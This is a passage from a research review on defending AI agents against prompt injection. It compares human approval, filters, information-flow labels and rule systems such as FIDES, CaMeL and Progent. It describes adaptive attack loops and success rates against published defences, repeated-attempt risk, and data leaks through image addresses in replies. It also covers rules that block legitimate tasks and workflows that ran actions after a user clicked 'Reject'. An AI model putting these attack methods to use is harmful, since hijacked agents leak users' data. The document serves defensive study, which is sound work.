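An endorsement can cover a single value instead of a whole email. In *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the user confirms one exact value for one named tool, with the original instruction and the source displayed. If she confirms an address for sending email, the agent can't use it in a payment tool. A mistaken confirmation therefore releases much less than endorsing the whole email would, but a list of ten items could need ten confirmations or more, which would undo most of the reduction in approval requests. The agent may also reuse a confirmed value with the same tool in later tasks, so a mistake can affect those tasks too.

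Software must also prevent an attacker from supplying the endorsement. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an endorsement has no effect if it appears in code that the agent built from untrusted data. Similarly, PRUDENTIA's model may select the question shown to the user, but ordinary code determines whether the user has to answer one.

### When there is nobody to ask

An agent that sorts email at three in the morning can't get either kind of permission. TCR@0 gives a rough idea of what it could still do. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed 80.0% of AgentDojo tasks with unlimited requests and 72.7% with none. FIDES fell from 78.9% to 57.1%, and the basic agent from 72.3% to 35.1%. These agents planned as if someone would answer, so an agent told that nobody would might plan differently and do a little better.

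A user can answer some questions before she leaves, as she does when she signs a payment mandate. Software can answer others by checking a value against a source that the attacker doesn't control. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, built an agent that works this way. For example, the agent may need to install a package that prints coloured text, and a forum post may suggest a name. A component that hasn't seen the suggestion works out what the name should be, and ordinary code then compares the two. An attacker can make the check fail but can't choose a value that will pass. No attack succeeded in their tests, but the agent completed only 31% or 39% of 36 ordinary computer tasks, depending on the model, compared with 58% for an unprotected agent. Some facts also have no independent source to check against. A laptop's specifications, for instance,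 may appear only in the seller's listing.

Whatever remains undecided needs a fallback.

**Refusing** is the simplest option. Nothing unsafe happens, and nobody has to review anything later. But some work doesn't get done, about 7 tasks in 100 for PRUDENTIA and 22 for FIDES in the GPT-5 results. Refusing can also do harm if the task is urgent, such as cancelling an order before it ships.

**Queuing** delays the work without discarding it. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a control layer that suspends an action until somebody approves it, a time limit expires or circumstances change. After approval, the software checks the action against the policy again before running it, which is sensible because the situation may have changed during the wait. If nobody answers in time, *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets the organisation choose between ending the action and continuing to hold it.

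The delay can hold up other work. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) reports on agents that write software from a specification and stop when they can do nothing more without a human decision. Three supervised runs ended early, with two, nine and six items waiting. The length of the queue depends heavily on the defence. At the GPT-5 rates, an agent that completed 100 tasks would generate about 9 requests with PRUDENTIA and 54 with FIDES. Reviews may also get worse when the queue is long. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that people who reviewed code from AI agents approved 30.1% of it in their early reviews and 36.8% later. They also commented less over time, and the code waited longer.

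Queues also fail for ordinary technical reasons. In the tests described in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), seven of 300 approvals never led to finished work, and two popular toolkits for building agents could lose work that a person had approved. Worse, four publicly shared workflows for the automation tool n8n carried out the protected action after the person clicked "Reject".

**Acting first and undoing later** lets agents work without waiting for human approval. In an unsupervised run of the Spec Growth Engine, a stand-in for the human answers the agents' questions provisionally, and leaves a question open if its confidence is below 0.6. The human can reverse any answer afterwards, but the agents must then undo the work that relied on it, so a late reversal can mean undoing a lot. The human still has to review every answer, so this approach doesn't reduce the attention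 required.

Undoing an action works for a calendar entry or a misfiled email, but not for the main harm in zero-click attacks, because nobody can recall data that an attacker has copied. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends looking at an action's consequences to judge whether it is reversible, since restoring a file doesn't retract a software release that already contains it. Actions that are harder to repair should get stronger checks before they happen.

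A cancellation window, which holds an outgoing message for an hour before sending it, falls between queuing and undoing. Unlike a queue, it sends the message even if nobody has looked at it, so it is little better than no check at all when the user is asleep.

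## Do the defences hold against an attacker who adapts?

The four positions on replacing the human check differ most over what happens after an attack fails. An employee who spots a phishing email may report it, and the security team can then block the sender and warn everyone else. An agent that ignores a planted instruction usually just finishes its task, so nobody learns about the attack. The attacker can send a reworded email the next day and keep trying until one works, since each attempt takes almost no effort.

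People who rely on resistant models and filters therefore have to show that attacks still fail when the attacker keeps trying. Supporters of labels and restricted access argue that repeated attempts help an attacker little, because a rule in ordinary code produces the same result whatever the email contains. If a person approves each action, every new attempt is another chance that they will click "yes" without reading.

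Most published success rates don't measure how well a defence holds against an attacker who adapts, because they come from static tests, which replay a fixed list of known attacks. A defence may do well on such a list only because its developers had already seen similar attacks. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a much better test.

### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against attackers who adapt. For most of these defences, the reported attack success rate had originally been near zero. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

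Nasr and colleagues tested ten of the defences on prompt injection and two on jailbreaks. Every attack followed the same loop: propose some text, try it on the defended model, score the result, and use the score to write something better. Usually a program ran the loop, but more than 500 people also attacked some of the defences by hand in an online contest. The researchers gave their programs generous computing power because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much computing power that would take.

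| Approach | Defence | Tested on | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt wording | Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt wording | RPO | Jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Training | StruQ | Prompt injection | Every case |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
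| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Prompt injection | Above 90% for each |
| Filter | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Every case |
| Hidden check | MELON | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of MELON |

Static tests had not revealed this. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

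The hidden checks are less effective when the attacker knows how they work. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If both runs produce the same tool call, MELON flags the call as caused by text in the tool results. The attack program beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about MELON's design, and 95% of the time with full information.

Many of the texts that got past the filters showed no obvious sign of harm, so a filter could only have caught them by also flagging many more harmless messages. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either.

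On a selected set of scenarios, the contestants succeeded in 100% and the search program in 69%, although the contestants had only limited information about the defences. The comparison slightly favours the contestants, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. But a popular product also has many attackers, and only one needs to succeed.

The test conditions favoured the attackers in some ways. Their search program had access to the filters' confidence scores, whereas an outsider who emails a company's agent may see nothing unless the attack works. The training methods in the table also used fixed sets of attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, only training that keeps generating new attacks has produced meaningful resistance. OpenAI now trains its models this way with GPT-Red, so the newest models may do much better than these twelve defences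 did.

None of the twelve defences used labels or restricted permissions. Five of the paper's fourteen authors also helped write the CaMeL paper, so they have some stake in that rival approach, but other teams have found similar results. Narisetty and colleagues cite one team whose adaptive attacks beat StruQ nearly every time on one benchmark. The same team's attacks beat SecAlign, a related method, 88% of the time on one benchmark and 46% on another.

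### How much repetition adds

If an attacker makes k independent attempts, each with probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is the same formula as for repeated approval requests.

Gray Swan measured how the risk really grew for Claude Opus 4.5, among the most resistant models of late 2025. According to The Decoder, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. (Narisetty and colleagues place these figures in coding environments, but Anthropic's system card for the model shows that the series comes from a broader benchmark, built from attacks that contestants had refined against many leading models.)

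Independent attempts would have given about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The real attempts were therefore correlated, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that 37% of the scenarios were immune to everything in the benchmark, and that attacks on the rest succeeded 7.5% of the time, which gives the same 4.7% overall. Ten attempts would then succeed in

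0.63 × (1 − 0.925^10) ≈ 34%

of scenarios, and a hundred attempts in 63%, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Three figures can't prove that the scenarios divide so neatly. If they roughly do, an attacker who has failed fifty times should give up on that target and try another, or find a new kind of attack.

In coding environments, the risk started lower and grew more slowly with repeated attempts. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in 0.3% of first attempts and in 10% of cases after 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, the figure after 200 attempts would have been 45%.

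Newer models start from a much lower attack success rate, but the risk still rises with repeated attempts. In September 2026 Anthropic reported Gray Swan's results for Claude Fable 5.1: 0.1% at one attempt, 0.7% at ten and 1.0% at fifteen. Opus 5's rate rose from 0.4% to 3.6% and then 4.8%, close to the 3.9% and 5.8% expected if attempts were independent. At rates this low, ten independent attempts carry nearly ten times the risk of one.

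The results also depend heavily on where the agent works. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in one coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in most cases. By July 2026 this weakness had mostly gone. Anthropic found that an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against Opus 5 in only one of 14 screen-based scenarios.

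An attacker can also repeat an attack by sending the same email to many people. The expected number of hijacked agents is the number of copies sent times p, the chance that each one succeeds, whether or not the attempts are independent. At a rate of 0.1%, an email to 10,000 inboxes would hijack ten agents on average. If the agents all ran on the same model, results would vary more from one email to the next, with most emails hijacking no agents and an occasional one hijacking hundreds.

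### The same model against a stronger attacker

Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then uses it to attack newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic has published three sets of results for Opus 5 with extended thinking. The probes in the table check tool results for planted instructions.

| Test of Opus 5 | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
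|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, earlier attacker | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| September 2026, earlier attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| September 2026, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The September tests included a filter from Anthropic's real products that passes a request to an older model, Opus 4.8, when it suspects the request involves hacking. With the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the answers in the Opus 5 test. Opus 4.8 is much easier to hijack, which probably explains most of the rise from 0.56% to 2.68%. The filter was meant to prevent misuse for hacking, but it had made hijacking more likely. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

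Gray Swan built the stronger attacker by training Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90%, although the model had not changed. The low rate evidently reflected the first attacker's weakness as much as the model's strength.

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well, because they can't train on the exact deployment they are attacking. That is a fair reason not to treat 90.93% as a forecast. Opus 4.8, rather than Opus 5, may also have given many of the answers, although Anthropic confirms that some attacks succeeded against Opus 5.

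Fable 5.1 did better. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, but only through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a hijacking. This is encouraging, though the filter determined which attacks reached Fable 5.1 and may have diverted the most dangerous ones.

The results also provide evidence on whether layers fail independently. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded by 80% for Opus 5 but by only 19% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 19.47% to 15.76%. Most of the attacks that worked on Sonnet 5 also got past the probes. A company that measured the probes on Opus 5 and assumed the same benefit for Sonnet 5 would badly overestimate its protection.

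With auto mode, which also checks the agent's actions, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios. But the attackers had developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not revise them to get past auto mode. The test was therefore static and does not show what an attacker who studied auto mode could do.

### Adaptive attacks on rules outside the model

Researchers have tested outside rules against adaptive attacks far less often. Narisetty and colleagues observe that developers of systems such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent have relied mostly on fixed benchmarks, as filter developers did before adaptive attacks broke their filters. In June 2026, Narisetty's team published a small adaptive test of Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules.

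The researchers ran their agent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in AgentDojo's banking, Slack and office accounts. They took eight ordinary tasks from each account, paired them with every attacker goal, and ran the study three times. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. The researchers then attacked the part of Progent easiest to manipulate, the language model that can loosen the rules after reading a tool's result. Only 2.6% of these adaptive attacks succeeded. Progent's developers had reported roughly 0.5% to 4.2% in their own adaptive tests with GPT-4o.

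Oddly, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the changes meant to influence the rule-writing model also made the planted instruction less forceful, so the agent followed it less often. The 2.6% rate may therefore be low partly because the attack was weak. The rate fell from 10.8% to 4.2% on the Slack tasks but rose from 1.9% to 3.7% on the banking tasks.

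The office tasks lower all the averages because no attack on them succeeded, even without Progent. The small model answered the user's question and did not act on the planted text. For Banking and Slack alone, the average attack success rate is about 39% without Progent, 6% with it and 4% under the adaptive attack.

The test covered one defence, one weak model and one type of attack. The result was stable across three runs, but that is little evidence about other tasks or better attackers. The researchers also work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent-security tools on the same principle as Progent. They acknowledge the test's limits and say only that the result is consistent with outside rules being harder to attack.

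A capable attacker would probably look for harm that the rules permit. Narisetty and colleagues name an attack that uses only authorised actions as an open threat. They also note that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two ways to leak data from their own system through side channels. SalesBleed, a commercial example, got round Salesforce's list of trusted addresses.

Rules enforced outside the model therefore fail differently from the model itself when attackers adapt. A gap in a rule lets every attack of the right kind through until someone closes it, and then that route stays closed. Retraining a model lowers the odds that an attack succeeds, but seldom to zero. Rules have an advantage, but only as long as defenders find the gaps faster than attackers do.

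### Whether lower rates buy time

Supporters can argue that filters are worth using even if some attacks succeed, because most attackers are less skilled than Gray Swan's, blocking most attacks prevents most of the harm, and an attacker who needs many attempts is more likely to be noticed. Anthropic makes the last point in its system cards. Even Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

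A little arithmetic shows when the argument about detection works. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads the defenders to notice the attacker and shut them out with probability d. If those chances stay the same throughout, the attacker succeeds before being shut out with probability

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and no failures are detected, a patient attacker is certain to succeed eventually. If the defenders notice 1% of failures, the attacker's chance of eventual success falls to about 50%, and if they notice 10%, it falls to 9%. Cutting the success rate per attempt to 0.1% as well lowers that chance to 1%. A better model and better monitoring therefore strengthen each other, and even a filter that is far from perfect can help a lot. But at the 18.21% success rate that the stronger attacker achieved against Opus 5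 with probes, the attacker still has a 69% chance of eventual success when defenders notice 10% of failures.

The reply therefore depends on d, and Anthropic gives no figure for it when making the argument. A filter that flags a message can at least alert someone, and a vendor that runs the model for many customers may spot a pattern that no single customer could. Rules enforced outside the model can also help, because software can record every tool call it refuses. Defenders have less evidence of an attack when a resistant model ignores a planted instruction without reporting it.

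Attackers can also hide their failed attempts from the target by buying the same product and practising on their own account, much as GPT-Red practised on a copy of the vending-machine agent. The vendor might notice these attempts, but the target's security team won't. Detection also does little for the earliest victims, because a company that notices an attack after the attacker has taken the data can only protect everyone else.

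### A test that would settle the matter

Published results don't show whether filters or outside rules work better, because the tests used different models, tasks and attackers. Narisetty and colleagues propose a common test for outside rules, based on AgentDojo's 629 attack cases. The attacker would know the rules and could keep refining the attack, for example by disguising where data came from, tricking users into endorsing it, or looking for side channels. The testers would record attack success, completed tasks, endorsement requests and running costs.

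*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that isolates one variable at a time. A test to decide between the positions should isolate the defence. Testers could protect one strong current model with filters, then labels, then restricted permissions, and give the same attackers the same budget against each version. Some attackers should be people, since contestants broke scenarios that Nasr and colleagues' search program could not.

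People with no defence to sell should run the test and report results after one, ten, a hundred and a thousand attempts. They should also count every kind of harm to the user, including false summaries and leaks through permitted routes. Otherwise, rules enforced outside the model would come out ahead almost by definition.

If more attempts raised attackers' success rate against filters but not against rules enforced outside the model, that would be strong evidence for enforcing security outside the model. If both rates rose, the priority would be to limit what a hijacked agent can reach. If the success rate against filters stayed near zero even after a thousand attempts by skilled people, it would be much harder to justify strict rules, which also prevent some legitimate work.

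The claim about detection needs a separate trial inside real companies. Security teams could send harmless test injections to working agents without warning the staff who monitor them, then record how many failed attempts anyone noticed and how quickly.

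## How much useful work survives strict rules?

Rules in ordinary code may hold up well against a persistent attacker, but they also block actions users want. A rule that stops a stranger's email from triggering a payment will also stop a genuine invoice from doing so. The agent then fails the task or interrupts someone. People often turn off safeguards that get in their way, as many Claude Code users did with its permission prompts. Most strict designs also require extra model calls, and someone has to write the rules.

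### Tasks with fixed steps and tasks without

Costa and colleagues, who built the label-checking agent FIDES, call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the stored data contains, so an agent can choose its steps before it reads anything. They call all other tasks data dependent.

The task "Send my three latest emails to a colleague" is data independent because the agent reads the mailbox and sends the emails whatever they say. Summarising them first adds a step, but the sequence is still fixed.

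The task "Check my three latest emails, and if one asks for a meeting, create the event" is data dependent, because the right sequence of actions depends on whether one of those emails asks for a meeting.

A user who tells an agent to "read this email and add the meeting to my calendar" has already said that there is a meeting, but the date, place and guests all come from the email, which a stranger may have written. If the email offers two dates, or the time clashes with another appointment, the email also affects what the agent does next.

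The policies that Costa's team tested let an agent create a calendar event from untrusted text if the event had no guests, since that discloses nothing. Adding guests sends them the details, so the policy required both a trusted context and guests who were already allowed to read the information. Meetings usually have guests, so this rule prevents leaks but also blocks much of what the user wanted. Even an event without guests leaves a stranger's text in the calendar, where another agent may later read it. The attack on Claude Desktop Extensions started from a calendar event.

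An isolated model that can only answer yes or no helps somewhat here if the developer can list the possible next steps in advance, but not if the worker tells her agent to do whatever the email asks. Narisetty and colleagues point out that for such tasks, systems such as CaMeL fall back on asking the user to approve the action, which brings back approval fatigue. They say nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks can be secured, and they consider this the deepest open problem in the field.

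Fixing an agent's steps in advance doesn't make a task safe. An agent can plan to pay a bill without reading it, but it still has to take the payee from the bill. In the FIDES tests, the payment policy checked only whether the agent had chosen to pay in a trusted context, and ignored the labels on the account number and the amount. A bank would surely require a trusted payee too, so its agent would complete fewer tasks than in the published results.

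### Completion rates on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed more AgentDojo tasks than a basic agent working under the same policies. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, completion rose from 41.9% to 50.0% with GPT-4o and from 44.4% to 60.8% with OpenAI's o1. FIDES therefore recovers some of the work lost to strict rules, but a basic agent with no rules completed about 84% of tasks with either model.

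The same paper gives a much smaller loss of 6.3%, which is the gap between FIDES and the basic agent with o1 when the policy checks are switched off. It measures how much the hidden variables hamper the model and excludes any work lost to the rules. With GPT-4o, that gap was 23.7 points.

The table compares each defence with an unprotected agent on AgentDojo. Narisetty's team reported the CaMeL figures in its comparison of published systems.

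| Defence | Model | Conditions | Completed without the defence | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES with policy checks | GPT-4o | No attacks | 84.3% | 50.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | o1 | No attacks | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | o3 | Under attack | 84% | 77% |
| Progent | Qwen2.5-7B | Under attack; 8 tasks from each of 3 sets | 45.2% | 27.1% |

CaMeL's loss of seven points is by far the smallest, but it was measured with a stronger model than the others and under attack. Attacks can disrupt an unprotected agent's work, which makes the loss from adding a defense look smaller. In the FIDES tests with GPT-4o, attacks cut the unprotected agent's completion rate from 84% to 72%, while FIDES stayed at 50%.

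Progent's loss comes from the small June 2026 test by Narisetty and colleagues, and it varied greatly by type of work. The agent completed 31.9% of banking tasks both with and without the defence, but completion fell from 47.5% to 20.8% on Slack tasks and from 56.3% to 28.5% on office tasks. No attack on the office tasks succeeded even without Progent, so the rules there roughly halved the completed work without preventing any successful attacks. The same weak model also wrote Progent's rules, whereas Progent's developers had used GPT-4o to write them. A better model might well have written rules that blocked less.

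AgentDojo's scoring isn't fully reliable on this question. Every travel task requires the agent to read untrusted text, yet an agent using GPT-4o was credited with completing 44% of them when that text was hidden from it and it had no way to open it. Costa and colleagues found that the agent sometimes guessed, for example by recommending the right hotel without seeing any reviews. With o1, the same agent scored only 4%.

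The rules were meant to stop some of the lost work. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocked the resulting payments by design. With o1, FIDES completed 56.2% of the banking tasks and 54.3% of the Slack tasks. The steps can be fixed in advance for 56% of the banking tasks and 57% of the Slack tasks, so a better model may not add much there unless somebody relaxes the policies. Office and travel tasks have more room for improvement. FIDES with o1 completed 64.5% of the office tasks and 68.0% of the travel tasks, although at least 90% of each have steps that can be fixed in advance.

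### Changing tasks: AgentDyn

About a fifth of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data dependent by Costa's classification. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply a narrower test in *AgentDyn* and find only six tasks that force an agent to change its plan partway through. They argue that a defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo just by making the agent stick to its first plan.

Their own benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, all of which require the agent to change its plan. A task takes about seven steps on average, twice as many as in AgentDojo, and the agent chooses from about 33 tools. Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a shop may email a one-time code before it accepts an order, or a friend may ask the user to buy her a light bulb and supply the password to her shopping account. An agent that ignores every instruction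 it finds in an email can't finish these tasks. But a rule based only on where text came from may treat the friend's request the same as an attack.

The table gives completion rates with no attacks. DRIFT, the only system in the table not described earlier, derives its rules from an initial plan and uses a validator to decide whether the agent may depart from that plan.

| Model | No defence | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
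|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 16.7% | 28.3% | 0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the twelve models tested. Li and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on a plan written in advance. Progent can update its rules, but it had trouble assigning permissions across so many tools, and its errors accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT did better with most models because its validator allows some changes of plan. Its collapse with GPT-5.1, a newer model than GPT-4o, suggests that DRIFT works badly with some models regardless of what its rules forbid.

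These models are now old. The only one from 2026, Kimi K2.5, had the best result with Progent, at 28.3%. These results are weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable, but even a better model can't complete a task if the rules forbid a step it requires.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Progent's rules stopped too few attacks in this test to justify the useful work they prevented. Successful attacks fell from five in 560 to one, while completed tasks fell from 43 in 60 to 10. With GPT-4o, the rules reduced the attack success rate far more, from 37.8% to 1.7%. However, most of the attacks were fixed templates, which the researchers acknowledge are weak against recent models. When they adapted their attacks to the scenarios, the success rate against an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.9% to 3.0%. A stronger attacker would presumably succeed more often, and the case for rules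 depends on how much more often.

Filters also reduced useful work. With ProtectAI, no model completed more than one task in 60, because the filter couldn't tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. PromptGuard2 barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5 when there were no attacks, but under attack, completion fell to 41.4% because the filter discards an entire tool result if it detects an injection anywhere in it. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had the best balance of usefulness and security, with 55.0% of tasks completed and 9.0% of attacks successful. In other tests, however, adaptive attacks have succeeded against it 96% of the time.

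AgentDyn probably exaggerates the loss for ordinary office work, since it includes only tasks chosen to disrupt a fixed plan. *AutoDojo (2026)*, a later benchmark, sorts the same 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. Only 12 leave open the choice of action, 30 leave open a parameter of the action, and 18 are fully specified. Even a fully specified purchase can run into an unexpected step, such as the emailed code, but a developer could foresee some of these steps and write a rule for them.

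### Longer tasks and teams of agents

Labels become more restrictive as data accumulates, so long tasks should suffer most. Gregory, Domico and colleagues studied this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), using a simulation with no language model. They randomly generated tasks of up to 20 tool calls, shared them among several agents, and counted the calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

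The arrangement of the agents affected how many calls were restricted. If every message passed through a central coordinator, the coordinator picked up every label and spread it. When four of 20 calls were sensitive, the share of restricted calls was about 5 percentage points higher with this layout than with an ideal one, in which agents exchange results directly and only when a task requires it. The gap widened as tasks grew longer. Using more agents reduced the share of restricted calls, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few particular agents. But adding agents also added connections to monitor. Five agents that can all talk to each other have 10 connections, while 20 agents have 190.

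No layout solved the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a safe way to relax labels. Their simulation didn't let agents relax or forget labels, and it left out hidden variables and endorsement, which are meant to slow the spread of labels. It also counted restricted calls rather than failed tasks, and a policy would permit many of those calls anyway.

### Is the comparison fair?

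Kolluri and colleagues object that such tests give only the unprotected agent the benefit of human approval, and correcting for this changes the result considerably. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed about as many AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone (72.7%) as a basic agent did with a person approving every consequential action (72.3%). A company that would otherwise insist on those approvals could therefore switch to PRUDENTIA without completing fewer tasks. With weaker models it would complete fewer, since PRUDENTIA completed 59.4% against the basic agent's 70.1% with o4-mini, and 42.5% against 72.2% with GPT-4o.

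The switch does require more computing. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA cost roughly 4 to 6 cents per task, compared with roughly 2 to 3 cents for FIDES and about 1 cent or less for a basic agent with labels. These are estimates from logs, and the researchers had not tried to reduce the cost. If a worker earns $30 an hour and takes 16 seconds over each approval, an approval costs about 13 cents, so saving one approval in every three or four tasks would cover PRUDENTIA's extra cost. Narisetty's team reports that CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and found that Progent needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task. That would be a serious expense for a company running millions of tasks.

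The objection is weaker for agents that mostly run without approvals, such as OpenAI's Dots. For them, the realistic alternative to strict rules is a resistant model working alone, and AgentDyn compares the two. Li and colleagues told every agent to finish its tasks without asking for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask had completed far fewer. Under these conditions, strict rules still greatly reduced the amount of work agents completed on changing tasks. Kolluri's team did not test PRUDENTIA on AgentDyn, and a result there would be more informative than another one on AgentDojo.

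### Adoption, and the work that already fits

Few products have adopted the general methods, and Microsoft's label checks for Agent Framework and Copilot CLI are experimental. One reason is that such systems can be difficult to install. A developer has to rewrite an agent to use CaMeL, but Progent can wrap an existing one, and Narisetty and colleagues consider that problem solved "at least in prototype". Writing the rules may be a bigger obstacle. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because each of the three sets of tasks would have needed its own extensive policies. Narrower rules, such as Salesforce's list of trusted addresses and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, have spread faster, perhaps because a vendor can write them once for every customer.

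Strict rules already suit tasks where the user names the action and the recipient, and strangers supply only the content. Examples include summarising a project's emails for a manager, forwarding documents to a named colleague, and collecting the month's invoices for the accounts department. Strict rules also suit buying a specified product within a signed spending limit, because ordinary code can check the price and the seller. They suit sorting messages into a short list of categories too, as long as a wrong category does little harm.

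Research that ends in a report to the user also fits within strict rules, if the software controls the links and images in the report. The agent can read anything because it takes no consequential action afterwards, although the report may repeat a stranger's false claims.

Strict rules work badly for jobs in which outsiders have to influence the agent's actions, such as working through a to-do list from an email or shopping across unfamiliar websites. For now, an agent doing such a job needs either a person to approve what it reads or access so limited that its owner could tolerate a hijacking.

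Nobody has published a good estimate of how much office work is predictable. AgentDojo's tasks are mostly predictable and AgentDyn's are unpredictable by design, so neither is a fair sample. A company could find out for itself by running the label checks for a month without blocking anything, then counting the legitimate actions they would have stopped.

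## Can the labels and checkpoints be trusted in real deployments?

The proofs behind label tracking assume that somebody has labelled all the data correctly and put a check on every route by which data can leave. In the AgentDojo tests, FIDES's developers knew which fields the attacks would use, but a company doesn't know this about real attacks.

### Wrong and missing labels

Costa and colleagues normally label a user's messages as trusted and public. If a worker pastes in a stranger's email, the agent trusts its instructions as if they were hers, and if she pastes in a list of salaries, the agent is allowed to send it to anyone. The design also accepts other labels for user messages, so with ordinary engineering work a developer could add a separate box for pasted material and label its contents untrusted and private. The separate box doesn't help if she then tells the agent to do whatever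 the pasted email asks, because the label records where the text came from and doesn't show how much authority she meant to give it.

In LLMbda, Garby and colleagues' programming language for agents, any value without a label counts as trusted and public. Developers therefore have to label only the exceptions, but if they forget to label the results of a web search, they have in effect switched off the checks on those results. The proof that LLMbda handles labels correctly still holds in that case, because it takes the initial labels as given. Software could instead treat unlabelled data as untrusted and secret. A forgotten label would then make the agent block too much, which users would soon notice and report, whereas in LLMbda it may go unnoticed until an attack succeeds.

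Many business records have several authors. In a customer record, an employee may set the credit limit while the customer types the delivery note. If the whole record has one label, the choice is between distrusting the credit limit and trusting the note. FIDES can label each field separately, although the version that Costa and colleagues tested gave a single label to any record nested inside another. An integrity label can also list everyone who might have written the data. When an agent combines two sources, these lists grow:

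{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

A policy could then accept text that only colleagues could have written and reject anything a customer might have touched.

A field is harder to label when a reliable system records it but an outsider can influence it. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change her bank password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The tests treated the amounts and dates of transactions as trusted and some of their descriptions as untrusted. The agent saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. It broke no rule, and there was no attack. But whoever sends a payment chooses its amount, so a stranger might be able to trigger the same action by sending the user money. The bank's record of the amount is accurate, which is enough for a monthly statement but perhaps not for deciding to change a password. Somebody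 has to judge whether an accurate record is enough for each use, and better software can't remove that need.

Costa and colleagues mention the shortcut of upgrading a document to trusted once a classifier has found no planted instructions in it, but they warn that this could weaken the guarantee. An attacker who got past the classifier, as Aim Labs got past one with EchoLeak, would also get the document labeled trusted.

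### Replies to the user

FIDES normally checks an agent's tool calls but not its replies to the user, and in EchoLeak the data left when the employee's browser displayed Copilot's reply. Hidden variables don't remove this danger, because FIDES can insert a variable's contents into a reply without the main model reading them. For example, if the isolated model summarises a stranger's email together with a confidential file, an instruction planted in the email could make it add an image to the summary whose address contains part of the file. The data could then leave when the reply appeared on the user's screen, even though the main model never read the instruction.

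The reply already has a label, so a developer can check it too, but the policy must treat the reply's words and the addresses in it differently. Only the user sees the words, but loading an image sends its address to whoever runs the server that hosts it. If the user is the only permitted reader of the data, the permitted-flow policy should reject the image. It is simpler never to load outside images and to show links as plain text. The FIDES tests applied a similar rule to outgoing messages, blocking any that contained an untrusted link.

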